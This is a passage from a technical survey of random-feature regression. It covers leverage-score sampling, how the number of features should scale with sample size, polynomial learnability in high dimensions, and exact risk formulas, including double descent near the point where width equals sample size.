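Σₖ βₖ² exp(−Nξₖ²/T) ≤ (T/(eN)) Σₖ βₖ²/ξₖ² = TM/(eN).

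This bound has no logarithm because a target in the kernel's function space has little weight on directions that random draws easily miss. The operator inequality has to cover every target with norm at most M at once, including one concentrated on a missed direction. It therefore requires enough draws to find all the important directions, which introduces the logarithm.

The constants in Lanthaler and Nelsen's theorem are too large for it to be useful for choosing N in practice. Even without label noise, the bound is at least 232,000 κM. At n = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01, the smallest allowed κ is 0.0027, so the bound is more than 600 times M. A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of at most M, because their features are at most 1 in size.

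### Sampling features by leverage

Bach (2015), in *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions*, showed that a better sampling distribution can bring the number of features needed close to the minimum. The method draws neurons with density q(w) = ℓ(w)/D relative to ν and divides each feature by √q(w). This rescaling leaves the limiting kernel unchanged, because the average of σσ/q under the new distribution equals the average of σσ under ν. The rescaling also divides each leverage by q(w), so every feature has leverage D. The required number of features therefore falls from order F log D to order D log D.

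In the example with one eigenfunction per neuron, a direction with eigenvalue κ has probability only κ/T under the original distribution, so finding it takes about T/κ draws. Under leverage sampling, its probability is 1/(2D), which is at least half that of any other direction.

No choice of features can do much better for all targets at once. Some combination of the first N + 1 eigenfunctions is orthogonal to all N features, so the features can't fit any of it. When scaled to norm one in the kernel's function space, this combination has a mean square of at least the (N + 1)-th eigenvalue. Getting the error below κ for every target of norm one therefore requires at least as many features as there are eigenvalues above κ. Bach proves that the upper and lower bounds, both in terms of the eigenvalues, match up to logarithms.

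The difficulty is that ℓ(w) depends on the unknown input distribution. Rudi and Rosasco suggest estimating it from the training inputs by

σ_wᵀ (K(X, X) + λI)⁻¹ σ_w,

where σ_w is the vector of the neuron's outputs at those inputs. Computing this exactly requires solving the n-by-n system that random features are supposed to avoid, so in practice one needs an approximation. Their theorems cover the exact leverages only.

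### Choosing N as n grows

Faster rates require assumptions about the kernel and the target, usually power laws. The eigenvalues are ξₖ² = k^(−α) with α > 1, so D is of order κ^(−1/α). The target satisfies f⋆ = L^r g for some g with finite mean square, or equivalently Σₖ βₖ²/ξₖ^(4r) < ∞. A larger r means a smoother target, and r = ½ means that the target lies in the kernel's function space.

For ½ ≤ r ≤ 1, one can choose the width in four steps.

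1. Choose κ as for the kernel itself. The squared bias is of order κ^(2r) and the noise term of order κ^(−1/α)/n. They balance at κ = n^(−α/(2αr+1)), where the excess risk is of order n^(−2αr/(2αr+1)).
2. Find the effective dimension D and the largest leverage F at this κ.
3. Take N of order F (D/(κF))^(2r−1), times a logarithm. This is Rudi and Rosasco's general condition, written in terms of D and F.
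4. Because the constants are unknown, refit with 2N features and the same λ. If the error on held-out data barely falls, N was large enough.

At r = ½, the third step again gives N of order F. At a given κ, smoother targets need more features because their bias is smaller and the feature error has to be reduced to the same level.

If one knows only that the features are bounded, F can be as large as order 1/κ. The third step then gives Rudi and Rosasco's sufficient number of features,

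N of order n^((α−1+2r)/(1+2αr)), up to a logarithm.

Defilippis and colleagues derive a smaller number from an exact formula for the risk. For ½ ≤ r ≤ 1, their minimal exponent is

1 − α/(2αr + 1).

Fewer features give a slower rate, so this exponent is exact under these assumptions. It is smaller than the sufficient exponent by 2(1 − r)(α − 1)/(2αr + 1), which is positive for r < 1.

For α = 2, r = ½ and n = 10⁶, the penalty per sample is κ = n^(−2/3) = 10⁻⁴, so λ = 100, and the excess risk is of order 10⁻⁴. The sufficient exponent of ⅔ gives about 10⁴ features, and the minimal exponent of ⅓ gives about 10². Both feature counts leave out constant factors.

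### Why the two exponents differ

The two results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the neurons. Defilippis and colleagues assume that quadratic forms in the vector (ξₖφₖ(w))ₖ stay close to their means, with exponential tails. The leverage ℓ(w) is such a quadratic form, with mean D and fluctuations of order √D at most. Under this assumption, almost every neuron has nearly the same leverage, so ordinary sampling works as well as leverage sampling. Setting F = D in the third step gives N of order Dκ^(1−2r), which has the minimal exponent. Rudi and Rosasco had therefore already shown that this exponent suffices for features of equal leverage. Defilippis and colleagues add that it is also necessary, which Rudi and Rosasco had left open.

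Features with one eigenfunction per neuron violate the concentration assumption, and for them the larger number is necessary. When α = 2 and βₖ = k^(−3/2), the borderline case of r = ½, the expected part of the target that no neuron can fit is about 0.82/N. At N = 100 this is 0.008, about 80 times the optimal risk, which is of order 10⁻⁴. Reducing it to 10⁻⁴ takes about 8,200 features. Such features occur in practice. Bach notes that for a periodic kernel with uniform inputs on an interval, the usual Fourier features are the eigenfunctions themselves.

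Features with enough symmetry are in the favourable case. If the weights and inputs are both uniform on spheres, no direction of w is special, so all neurons have equal leverage. The spline features on an interval in Rudi and Rosasco's experiments also have equal leverage. For sample sizes n from 1,000 to 10,000, they measured how many features bring the excess risk within 5% of the kernel's, first with α = 8 and r = 11/16, then with α = 4 and r = 7/8. For these two settings, the predicted number of features grows with n with exponents ⅓ and ½ under equal leverage, compared with 0.70 and 0.59 for features known only to be bounded. The measured numbers agreed with the equal-leverage predictions to within one standard deviation.

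On real data, the exponent depends on how unequal the neurons' leverages are. A few high-leverage neurons matter only if they are the main source of a direction needed to fit the target.

The number of features needed for the guarantee is much larger than the rates suggest. At κ = 10⁻⁴ and α = 2, the effective dimension is 157, so 100 features can't span all the active directions. With equal leverages and δ = 0.01, the operator inequality requires about 18,000 features. With one eigenfunction per neuron, the largest leverage is about 16,400 and the requirement rises to 1.9 million features, more than the number of samples. The exponents show how to scale N as n grows, but one has to find the starting value of N by experiment.

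### Too few features or too small a penalty

The formula of Defilippis and colleagues also gives the rate when N or λ is badly chosen. The table shows its results for α = 2, r = ½ and n = 10⁶ with noisy labels, leaving out constants.

| N | λ | Excess risk | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10⁻² | Too few features to fit the target |
| 100 or more | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | Optimal rate |
| 100 | below 100 | 10⁻⁴ | Optimal rate |
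| 1,000 or more | 1 | 10⁻³ | Label noise |
| well above 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | Label noise |

With too few features, the network can't represent part of the target, so beyond some sample size, neither more data nor a different penalty will reduce the risk.

With too small a penalty, a wide network fits label noise in directions that a suitable λ would suppress. In the last row, the excess risk doesn't fall with n at all. A network with only 100 features avoids this because its effective ridge is larger. Defilippis and colleagues prove that the formula tracks the actual risk, but their proof covers only part of this range, including the optimal penalty when the network is wide enough.

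Setting N close to n is a poor choice when the penalty is tiny, because at N = n the formula grows like λ^(−1/2) as λ goes to zero. Li and colleagues study the case without a penalty, and their bounds contain a factor proportional to N/(N − n) for N > n and to n/(n − N) for N < n. For N < n and a Gaussian kernel, they need about n^(3/4) features to reduce the feature error to n^(−1/2). At n = 10⁶, this is about 32,000 features, compared with 1,000 for √n.

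A penalty can be too small even without label noise. For a given number of features N, Ming and Yu define a critical penalty as the smallest penalty κ at which N still meets their threshold. As κ falls below this value, their bound on the approximation error stops improving, while their bound on the output weights grows like κ^(−1/2).

### Rougher and smoother targets

The results so far assume r between ½ and 1. Nguyen and Mücke extend the bounded-feature results in both directions. With β = 1/α, the exponents of N in their theorem are

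- 1/(2r + β) for r < ½, if 2r + β > 1
- (1 + β(2r − 1))/(2r + β) for ½ ≤ r ≤ 1
- 2r/(2r + β) for r > 1,

each with a factor log n. The middle case is Rudi and Rosasco's exponent again. For r > 1, the number of features is the inverse of the optimal excess risk, up to the logarithm. Ridge regression can't use smoothness beyond r = 1, but gradient descent can. Stopping it after t steps has an effect similar to a penalty of κ = 1/t, and the theorem covers both methods.

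Targets with r < ½ lie outside the kernel's function space, and the formula requires more features for them than at r = ½. With β = 1, the exponent rises from ½ towards 1 as r falls from ½ to 0, because rougher targets call for a smaller κ, which increases the possible leverage. Nguyen and Mücke describe their requirement in this case as much smaller than at r = ½, which contradicts the formula.

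Equal leverages also reduce the number of features that suffices when r < ½. The minimal exponent of Defilippis and colleagues is then 1/(2αr + 1), so N is of the order of the effective dimension. At α = 2, r = 0.3 and n = 10⁶, this is about 530 features. For features known only to be bounded, the figure is 285,000 before the logarithmic factor.

Ming and Yu consider the other extreme, very smooth targets without label noise. They fit the target function itself rather than n samples of it, and draw Fourier features by leverage score. For targets with s derivatives, the root-mean-square error falls as (N/ln N)^(−s/d). For targets whose frequencies all lie below a fixed limit, it falls faster than exponentially in (N/ln N)^(1/d). With probability at least 1 − δ, a single draw of the features achieves the rate for every target in the class.

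This accuracy comes with a numerical problem. A few directions describe smooth features almost completely, so the features are close to linearly dependent. Ming and Yu prove that the singular values of the feature matrix decay exponentially for tanh features and faster than exponentially for Fourier features. As a result, solving for the output weights without a penalty amplifies rounding errors.

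These rates depend explicitly on the input dimension d, while the power-law exponents depend on it only through α. For a kernel whose function space consists of functions with s derivatives, α = 2s/d, so at a fixed s the eigenvalues decay more slowly as d grows, and the effective dimension at a given κ increases. In Ming and Yu's rates, doubling (N/ln N)^(1/d) takes about twice as many features when d = 1, but over a thousand times as many when d = 10.

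## High-dimensional inputs: which part of the target can be fitted

The power-law rates describe a fixed kernel as the sample grows, so their constants can include factors that depend on the input dimension d. With hundreds of input coordinates, those factors can exceed n. The alternative is to let d grow together with N and n, for example N = d^1.5 and n = d^2.5, and ask which part of the target the network fits in the limit. If the inputs have no preferred direction, whether the network fits a component of the target depends only on that component's polynomial degree.

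### Counting polynomials on a sphere

Let the inputs be uniform on the sphere of radius √d and the weight vectors uniform on the unit sphere. Every function of the input with finite mean square is then a sum of spherical harmonics. The harmonics of degree k are the polynomials of degree k that are uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the number of independent harmonics of degree k is

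B_k = C(d + k − 1, k) − C(d + k − 3, k − 2),

where the second term is zero for k < 2. The first term counts the monomials of degree k. The second removes those that duplicate a lower degree, because x₁² + … + x_d² is constant on the sphere. At d = 100 there are 5,050 monomials of degree two and 5,049 harmonics. There are also 100 linear harmonics, 171,600 cubic ones and about 4.4 million of degree four. For large d, B_k is close to d^k/k!.

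By rotational symmetry, all harmonics of the same degree have the same kernel eigenvalue. If s_k is the contribution of degree k to a neuron's mean square output, each of the B_k harmonics has eigenvalue s_k/B_k, which is of order d^(−k). For the shifted ReLU σ(t) = max(t − ½, 0), s₁ is about 0.095, s₂ about 0.062 and all higher degrees together about 0.013. At d = 100 the eigenvalues are roughly 10⁻³ for linear harmonics, 10⁻⁵ for quadratic ones and 3 × 10⁻⁸ for cubic ones. Unlike the smooth decay k^(−α), this spectrum has long flat steps, each lower than the last by a factor of order d.

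### The smaller of N and n sets the degree

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, determined the risk when N and n both grow as powers of d. Suppose that, for some integers ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ and some fixed δ > 0,

- n lies between d^(ℓ₁+δ) and d^(ℓ₁+1−δ)
- N lies between d^(ℓ₂+δ) and d^(ℓ₂+1−δ)
- N and n differ by a factor of at least d^δ.

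Let ℓ be the smaller of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and let f_>ℓ be the part of the target made of harmonics above degree ℓ. With high probability, the excess risk is

R(n, N) = ‖f_>ℓ‖² + o(1),

where o(1) vanishes as d grows if the noise variance and slightly more than the second moment of the target stay bounded. The network fits the target's components up to degree ℓ and nothing above. The result holds for every ridge penalty from zero up to the order of the larger of 1 and n/N.

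Misiakiewicz and Montanari put the same result in terms of the two limits:

R(n, N) = max{R(n, ∞), R(∞, N)} + o(1).

The total error is the larger of the two errors, not their sum, because they overlap. With a small sample, the parts of the target above degree ℓ₁ can't be fitted, and with a narrow network, those above degree ℓ₂ can't be fitted, so one set of unfitted parts contains the other.

Counting dimensions explains both thresholds. N neurons span a space of at most N dimensions, and approximating every polynomial of degree ℓ takes about d^ℓ/ℓ! dimensions. The same argument applies to the sample size n, because a kernel predictor is a combination of the n functions K(xⱼ, ·). These functions are themselves random features, with the training inputs in place of the weight vectors. Mei and colleagues use this to prove that no method based on the same kernel, whatever its loss function,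 can fit the higher-degree parts of the target from n samples.

### A width of 1,000 in 100 dimensions

In an example with d = 100, N = 1,000 and the target x₁ + x₁x₂, the linear part has mean square 1 and the quadratic part 0.98. The width N lies between d and d², so the theorem predicts that the network fits x₁ but not x₁x₂, with an excess risk of 0.98. Raising the sample size n from 30,000 to 300,000 would not change this prediction. The kernel limit would fit both parts at either sample size, so the finite-width gap accounts for nearly all of the excess risk.

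With N = 30,000 and n = 1,000, the predicted risk is again 0.98, but now the gap to the kernel limit is close to zero. The kernel limit can't learn x₁x₂ from 1,000 samples either, so widening the network wouldn't help.

The theorem describes the limit, and d = 100 is not very large, but a symmetry argument gives a bound that holds at this dimension. On average over draws of the neurons, the features capture the same share of every quadratic harmonic. The shares of 5,049 uncorrelated harmonics sum to at most N = 1,000, so the average share is at most 1,000/5,049, or about 20%. Even the best output weights therefore leave an average excess risk of at least 0.79.

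Mei and colleagues ran a simulation at d = 50 with the shifted ReLU, no label noise and no ridge penalty. The degree-one and degree-two parts of their target each have mean square 0.4, and the degree-three and degree-four parts each have 0.1. The theory predicts an excess risk of 0.6 once the smaller of N and n is well above 50, 0.2 once it is well above 2,500, and 0.1 once it is well above 125,000. Swapping the values of N and n barely changed the measured risk, which stayed clearly above zero even when both were about 125,000. To fit the whole target, N and n would both have to be far above d⁴, or 6.25 million.

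### Why high degrees act as a ridge penalty

The proof for the kernel limit starts by splitting the kernel matrix by degree:

K(X, X) = Σₖ (s_k/B_k) Y_k Y_kᵀ,

where Y_k is the n-by-B_k matrix of the degree-k harmonics at the training inputs. Low and high degrees behave in opposite ways, depending on whether Y_k has more rows or more columns.

For each degree k up to ℓ, the matrix Y_k has far more rows than columns, so the sample averages in Y_kᵀY_k/n are close to their expectations, which form the identity matrix. The degree-k part of the kernel matrix has low rank, and its non-zero eigenvalues are close to n s_k/B_k. These eigenvalues are at least of order n/d^ℓ, which grows with d.

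Above degree ℓ, there are far more columns than rows. On the sphere, the squares of all degree-k harmonics at any input sum to exactly B_k, so degree k contributes exactly s_k to every diagonal entry. Its off-diagonal entries have standard deviation s_k/√B_k. Together they move the eigenvalues away from s_k by a relative amount of order √(n/B_k), which vanishes. Adding up the high degrees gives

K(X, X) ≈ (low-degree part) + γI, with γ = Σ_{k>ℓ} s_k.

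The constant γ adds to the ridge penalty λ, giving a total penalty of λ + γ. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation. The fit is close to ridge regression on polynomials of degree ℓ, and the part of the target that these polynomials miss acts as extra label noise. This noise averages out because there are many more samples than coefficients, which number about d^ℓ/ℓ!. The penalty λ + γ hardly shrinks the coefficients, because it is small compared with n/d^ℓ.

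This built-in penalty is why λ can be zero, as in Wang and Zhu's results. The predictor then fits every noisy label exactly by adding a narrow spike at each training input. At a new input, the spikes have a mean square of order n/d^(ℓ+1), so they contribute almost nothing to the risk. With the power-law kernels, by contrast, a wide network with a tiny penalty predicted badly. When the eigenvalues are k^(−2), those beyond the n-th sum to only about 1/n, which is too little to act as a penalty.

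For the kernel limit, Mei and colleagues prove a more detailed version that doesn't require gaps between eigenvalues. The predictor multiplies the target's component along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue e by

ne/(ne + λ + γ).

The model fits a component of the target if the sample size n times the component's eigenvalue is far above the total penalty, and misses the component if this product is far below it. On the sphere, all harmonics of the same degree cross this threshold at about the same sample size, so the risk falls in steps as n grows.

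Applying the same decomposition to the matrix of correlations between neurons gives an estimate for a finite network with unlimited data. The best output weights capture about Ne/(Ne + γ) of each harmonic. For the shifted ReLU at d = 100 and ℓ = 1, γ is 0.075. With 1,000 neurons, the network captures about 93% of x₁ and 14% of x₁x₂, so the excess risk is about 0.92. The limiting value of 0.98 is a fair approximation, although the separation between degrees is far from complete.

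### Hypercontractivity

Controlling these matrices requires bounds on how often a harmonic takes unusually large values. The sphere has a strong property of this kind, called hypercontractivity. Mei and colleagues use a version that William Beckner proved in 1992. For every polynomial p of degree ℓ on the sphere and every q ≥ 2,

(E|p(x)|^q)^(2/q) ≤ (q − 1)^ℓ E[p(x)²].

The constant doesn't depend on d. When q = 4, for example, the fourth moment is at most 9^ℓ times the square of the second moment.

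The inequality rules out functions concentrated on rare inputs. If a function is non-zero on only a thousandth of the inputs, its fourth moment is at least 1,000 times the square of its second moment, and a small sample may include none of those inputs. The general theorem of Mei and colleagues also requires the inequality to hold for functions of the weights, which excludes the earlier example in which each feature is a single eigenfunction.

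A tail bound follows from the moments. Scale p so that E[p(x)²] = 1. By Markov's inequality,

P(|p(x)| ≥ t) ≤ E|p(x)|^q/t^q ≤ ((q − 1)^(ℓ/2)/t)^q.

Now choose q so that q − 1 = (t/e)^(2/ℓ), where e is the base of natural logarithms. The expression in the outer brackets becomes 1/e, and for t ≥ e

P(|p(x)| ≥ t) ≤ exp(−q) ≤ exp(−c t^(2/ℓ)), with c = e^(−2/ℓ).

The tail of a degree-ℓ polynomial is sub-Gaussian for ℓ = 1 and sub-exponential for ℓ = 2, but for ℓ = 3 the exponent is only t^(2/3). Bernstein's inequality requires the qth moment to grow no faster than q! times a constant to the power q. The qth moment of a degree-ℓ polynomial can grow like q^(ℓq/2), which is too fast when ℓ > 2, as it was for the degree-four features with Gaussian weights.

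Polynomials are bounded on the sphere, so each has a finite ψ₁ norm, but this norm can grow with d. For the degree-ℓ harmonic that depends on a single direction, it is of order d^(ℓ/2−1) when ℓ ≥ 2. A sub-exponential bound that treats the norm as a constant would be wrong by a power of d, which matters because the theorem separates N, n and the degrees by powers of d.

Hypercontractivity bounds the largest value of |p| over n inputs by a quantity of order (ln n)^(ℓ/2), which becomes negligible compared with d^δ as d grows, though d may have to be very large. For 10,000 inputs and a failure probability of 1%, the tail bound limits the largest value to 10 for degree one, 38 for degree two and 519 for degree four. The theorem's proof therefore gives little information about accuracy at d = 100, where the evidence comes from simulations and from estimates like the one above.

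### Width beyond the sample size

For a finite network, the matrix K_N(X, X) splits in the same way, except that averages over N neurons replace the expectations. If N is at least n^(1+δ), the neurons far outnumber the polynomials of degree ℓ, so the low-degree part is close to that of the limiting kernel. The high-degree part is also close to γI, with the same γ, because its fluctuations are of relative order √(n/N) or smaller. The network and the kernel limit therefore solve almost the same ridge problem and have the same risk to leading order.

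Once N ≥ n^(1+δ), adding neurons only reduces fluctuations that are already vanishing. It can't lower the risk, because the remaining error comes from the part of the target that can't be learned from n samples. It also doesn't raise the risk, even when there are many times more parameters than samples, because K_N is an average over neurons, so it doesn't grow as neurons are added, and the extra penalty γ stays in place. Mei and colleagues attribute the exact form of this condition mainly to their proof technique. However, when N and n are of the same order, the risk can be higher, with a peak near N = n.

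The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. With n = d^1.8 samples and N = d^1.2 neurons, both numbers lie between d and d², so the network matches the kernel limit to leading order with far fewer neurons than samples. More neurons are needed only when the sample is large enough to fit polynomial components of a degree that the network is too narrow to represent.

Rudi and Rosasco show that about √n log n features are enough. At d = 100 and n = 1,000, however, √n is 32, and 32 neurons capture at most 32% of a linear target on average, while the kernel limit fits most of it. Mei and colleagues attribute this apparent conflict mainly to how the two results treat the target. Their own theorem gives the risk for one particular target as d grows, whereas Rudi and Rosasco bound the worst case over targets of limited norm in the kernel's function space, up to constants and at a fixed dimension.

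They are consistent because the target's norm grows with d. For the shifted ReLU, the linear target x₁ has squared norm d/s₁, or about 1,050 at d = 100. Dividing by √n gives a bound of 33, which is uninformative for a target with mean square 1. In general, a harmonic of degree ℓ has a squared norm of order d^ℓ, so the bound becomes informative only when √n exceeds d^ℓ. At that point, √n neurons are also enough to represent degree ℓ.

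### What depends on the inputs and the activation

The sphere is not essential. Mei and colleagues prove the same result for inputs with independent random coordinates of ±1, where products of distinct coordinates replace the harmonics. There are 4,950 such products of degree two at d = 100. Their general theorem covers other distributions under four main conditions:

- The leading eigenfunctions are hypercontractive, in the inputs and in the weights.
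- After removal of the leading eigenfunctions, K(x, x) is nearly the same at all sampled inputs, and the analogous quantity is nearly the same for all neurons.
- The eigenvalues don't decay too quickly, so that a substantial γ remains.
- A gap separates the eigenvalues of the fitted directions from the rest.

The activation must contain every degree the network is supposed to fit, and some higher degrees to supply γ. The ordinary ReLU fails the first requirement because, apart from its linear part, it contains only even degrees. Without biases, a ReLU network therefore never fits a cubic harmonic, however large N and n are. Shifting the ReLU by ½ restores the missing degrees.

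Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that the kernel result also applies to infinitely wide, fully connected networks of any depth in the lazy regime, because the kernels of these networks have the same rotational symmetry. Depth alone therefore doesn't remove the steps, but networks that train their first layer substantially can do better.

Real inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which breaks the symmetry that produces the steps. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs whose j-th coordinate has variance proportional to j^(−α), with total variance one. For a kernel that depends on the inner product of its inputs, the eigenvalue of a product of coordinates is, up to constants, the product of those coordinates' variances. Polynomials of the same degree no longer share an eigenvalue, and those in high-variance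 coordinates become learnable first.

For α < 1, an effective dimension of order d^(1−α) replaces d for targets in the leading coordinates. This effective dimension is the total variance divided by the largest variance, and it differs from the kernel's effective dimension at a given penalty. A quadratic function of the first coordinate needs about d^(2(1−α)) samples instead of d², while for a quadratic function of the last coordinate the exponent stays at two. Wortsman and Loureiro conclude that equal variances are the worst case, but this holds only for powers of d, ignoring constant factors. At d = 100 and α = ½, the squared inverse of the relevant variance is about 350 for the first coordinate and about 35,000 for the last, compared with 10,000 when the variances are equal.

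Their risk theorem covers a special kernel built from Hermite polynomials, the Gaussian counterparts of spherical harmonics. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, August 2026) extends the analysis to general polynomial kernels of the inner product. It assumes that the target's coefficients fall with the coordinate index as a power law. If they fall fast enough, the kernel learns degree m from about d^(m(1−α)) samples. At α = ¼, the quadratic part takes about d^1.5 samples, which is 1,000 instead of 10,000 when d = 100. If the coefficients fall slowly, the sample thresholds remain at whole powers of d.

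In both situations, as in the spherical case, the high-degree terms of the kernel act as an extra ridge penalty, and the error from label noise peaks when n is near a whole power of d, although the peaks shrink as α approaches one. For α > 1, a few coordinates carry most of the variance, and the effective dimension stays finite as d grows. The kernel's eigenvalues then decay as a power law with the same exponent α as the input variances. For smooth enough targets, Rizzi and colleagues recover the classical power-law rates in n.

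Both papers treat only the kernel limit, so they don't establish how many neurons a network needs on such inputs. N neurons still can't represent more than N independent directions. But with unequal variances, the leading N directions include both low-degree functions of many coordinates and high-degree functions of a few. The required width therefore depends on where the target lies among the kernel's eigenfunctions, not only on its polynomial degree.

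## Exact risk formulas when width and sample size are comparable

The results for powers of d assume that N and n differ by a growing factor. When N and n are of the same order, the risk can be far above both R(n, ∞) and R(∞, N). None of the bounds so far describe it accurately, but exact formulas do, and some cases are simple enough to work out by hand.

### Why upper bounds fail near N = n

The bounds for a fixed sample depend on the norm of K_N − K, which is of order √(n/N). At N = 2n this is of order one, and because the constant is unspecified, the bounds are consistent both with a network that matches the kernel limit and with one that has twice its risk.

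Uniform convergence, the classical way to bound the population risk, bounds the risk of a fitted model by the lowest risk in its class plus twice the largest train-test gap of any model in the class. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, point out that networks trained to fit their labels almost exactly fall outside this framework. If the training error is zero, the train-test gap equals the whole population risk, so the bound is at least twice the risk it bounds. Adding neurons also enlarges the class, so the second term can't shrink, even where the actual risk falls.

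### The peak at N = n

Suppose λ is close to zero. With fewer neurons than samples, the network can't fit all the labels. At N = n it can usually fit them in exactly one way, which is found by solving a square system of equations. Some singular values of a large random square matrix are close to zero, so the solution has very large output weights and predicts badly at new inputs. With N > n there are many exact solutions, and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty gives the one with the smallest weights. Each additional neuron enlarges the set of exact solutions. In the earlier Gaussian example with equal eigenvalues, the smallest eigenvalue of K_N is close to 0 at N = n, 0.09 at N = 2n and 0.25 at N = 4n.

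As the width grows, the risk therefore falls, rises to a peak at N = n and falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Mei and Montanari derived the whole curve in the proportional limit, where N, n and d tend to infinity with N/d and n/d fixed. Let f₁ be the linear part of the target and f_>1 the part of higher degree. The excess risk converges to

‖f₁‖² B + ‖f_>1‖² + (τ² + ‖f_>1‖²) V,

where B and V are explicit functions of N/d, n/d, the penalty and the activation. For a linear target with mean square 1, no label noise, ReLU features and n = 3d, letting λ go to zero in their formula gives these values:

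| Width N | n/2 | n | 1.1n | 2n | 10n | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk | 0.62 | diverges | 1.48 | 0.17 | 0.044 | 0.028 |

The risk with n/2 neurons is about the lowest to the left of the peak, so every network with more than about 1.25n neurons does better than the best one with fewer than n. Mei and Montanari simulated this case at several input dimensions, averaging 20 draws for each point, with penalties equivalent to λ = 3 × 10⁻⁸ and λ = 0.003 here. The averages agreed closely with the formula at both penalties.

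The peak occurs even though these labels contain no noise. In ordinary linear regression on random inputs, the features can represent the target exactly, and only the variance due to label noise diverges. Here n ReLU neurons can't represent a linear function exactly, and the part they miss disturbs the fit as noise would. Both the bias and the variance diverge at N = n and decrease steadily beyond it.

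The higher-degree part of the target also acts as noise. Mei and Montanari compared three cases with d = 100 and n = 300. One had the target x₁ and label noise of variance 0.5, and the other two had the noiseless targets x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2. The non-linear part of each noiseless target also has mean square 0.5, and the three population risk curves nearly coincide.

A larger penalty λ lowers the peak. With the best λ at each width N, the risk decreases steadily as N grows and the peak disappears. For very wide networks, the best λ is zero when the ratio ‖f₁‖²/(τ² + ‖f_>1‖²) exceeds s₁/γ, where s₁ is the linear part of a neuron's mean square output and γ is the built-in penalty. Above this threshold, which is 2.75 for the ReLU, γ alone already regularises more than is optimal.

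In these results, the dimension grows with λ > 0 fixed, and λ goes to zero afterwards. Mei and Montanari conjecture that exact interpolation with the smallest weights has the same limiting risk.

### Targets of higher degree

In the proportional limit, a network can learn only the linear part of the target. Hu and colleagues extend the analysis to N and n proportional to any powers of d, for inputs and weights on spheres. If both are of order d^ℓ for a whole number ℓ, the network fits the parts of the target below degree ℓ. The risk from the rest follows the proportional formula, with the degree-ℓ part replacing the linear part and d^ℓ/ℓ! replacing d.

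For example, at d = 100, a purely quadratic target with n = 15,000 samples corresponds to a linear target with n = 3d. The risk depends on the activation through the ratio of its degree-ℓ part to its higher-degree part, which for the ReLU is 7.1 at degree two and 2.75 at degree one. In the limit λ → 0, the excess risk for N > n is 0.006 + 0.064 n/(N − n) for the quadratic target and 0.028 + 0.145 n/(N − n) for the linear one.

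If N and n are of the same order but lie strictly between two whole powers of d, no degree is partly learned. Let U be the mean square of the part of the target that the network can't learn. As λ goes to zero, the excess risk for N > n becomes

U + (U + τ²) n/(N − n).

In the earlier example with d = 100 and the target x₁ + x₁x₂, U is 0.98 when N and n are both between 100 and 10,000. The theorem for well-separated N and n predicts an excess risk of 0.98 throughout that range. The new formula gives 1.96 at N = 2n and 1.09 at N = 10n.

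The condition for matching the kernel limit is also more precise here. The earlier theorem required N ≥ n^(1+δ), but here N/n only has to tend to infinity. If N/n stays fixed, a fixed gap from the limit generally remains when λ is small.

Hu and colleagues checked the formula at d = 100 with 12,500 samples, an activation with quadratic and cubic parts, and label noise of variance 0.04. The risk and the size of the output weights, averaged over 100 trials, matched the predictions, and both peaked at N = n. The risk follows a single U-shaped curve when plotted against the size of the weights instead of N. Their proof assumes that the target's coefficients of degree ℓ and above are random, so it covers typical targets but not every target.

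The risk of the kernel limit can also peak near n = d^ℓ/ℓ!, which is 5,000 samples for ℓ = 2 and d = 100. The built-in penalty keeps these peaks finite. Widening the network doesn't remove them, because they depend on the number of samples relative to the number of polynomials.

### A formula for any set of eigenvalues

The formulas above depend on the symmetry of the sphere. Defilippis and colleagues give a formula that uses only the kernel's eigenvalues ξₖ², the target's coefficients βₖ, the noise variance τ², and N, n and λ. It is a deterministic equivalent, meaning a non-random formula that approximates the random risk with a stated error.

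The formula starts from two positive numbers, ν₁ and ν₂. The equation for ν₂ is

1 + n/N − √((1 − n/N)² + 4λ/(Nν₂)) = (2/N) Tr(Σ(Σ + ν₂)⁻¹),

and ν₁ follows from it:

ν₁ = (ν₂/2) [1 − n/N + √((1 − n/N)² + 4λ/(Nν₂))].

These equations look less complicated after some rearranging. Let D = Tr(Σ(Σ + ν₂)⁻¹) be the effective dimension at ν₂. The two equations are then equivalent to

ν₁ = (λ/n)/(1 − D/n) and ν₂ = ν₁/(1 − D/N).

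The penalty per sample starts at λ/n. The finite sample raises it to ν₁, and the finite width raises it further to ν₂. The step from ν₁ to ν₂ has the same form as the effective ridge of Jacot and colleagues, but it uses the eigenvalues of the kernel instead of those of the kernel matrix.

Now let D₂ = Tr(Σ²(Σ + ν₂)⁻²) and define

- Υ = (N/n) [(1 − ν₁/ν₂)² + (ν₁/ν₂)² D₂/(N − D₂)]
- χ = Tr(Σ(Σ + ν₂)⁻²)/(N − D₂).

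The predicted excess risk, averaged over the label noise, is the sum of

- bias = (ν₂²/(1 − Υ)) Σₖ βₖ² (1 + χξₖ²)/(ξₖ² + ν₂)²
- variance = τ² Υ/(1 − Υ).

Without the factors involving Υ and χ, the bias would be the error of ridge regression with unlimited data and penalty ν₂, which leaves a share ν₂/(ξₖ² + ν₂) of each coefficient unfitted. The term with χ adds error from the random choice of neurons. The factor 1/(1 − Υ) amplifies the total and produces the peak, because 1 − Υ shrinks like √λ at N = n.

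Two limits recover simpler formulas. As N goes to infinity, ν₁ and ν₂ merge into a single ν that solves n − λ/ν = Tr(Σ(Σ + ν)⁻¹), and the excess risk becomes that of kernel ridge regression:

R(n, ∞) = [ν² Σₖ βₖ²/(ξₖ² + ν)²]/(1 − D₂/n) + τ² D₂/(n − D₂).

As n goes to infinity instead, ν₁ goes to zero and ν₂ tends to the solution ν of Tr(Σ(Σ + ν)⁻¹) = N. The variance vanishes, leaving the error of the best output weights,

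R(∞, N) = ν Σₖ βₖ²/(ξₖ² + ν),

which doesn't depend on λ.

### What the theorem guarantees

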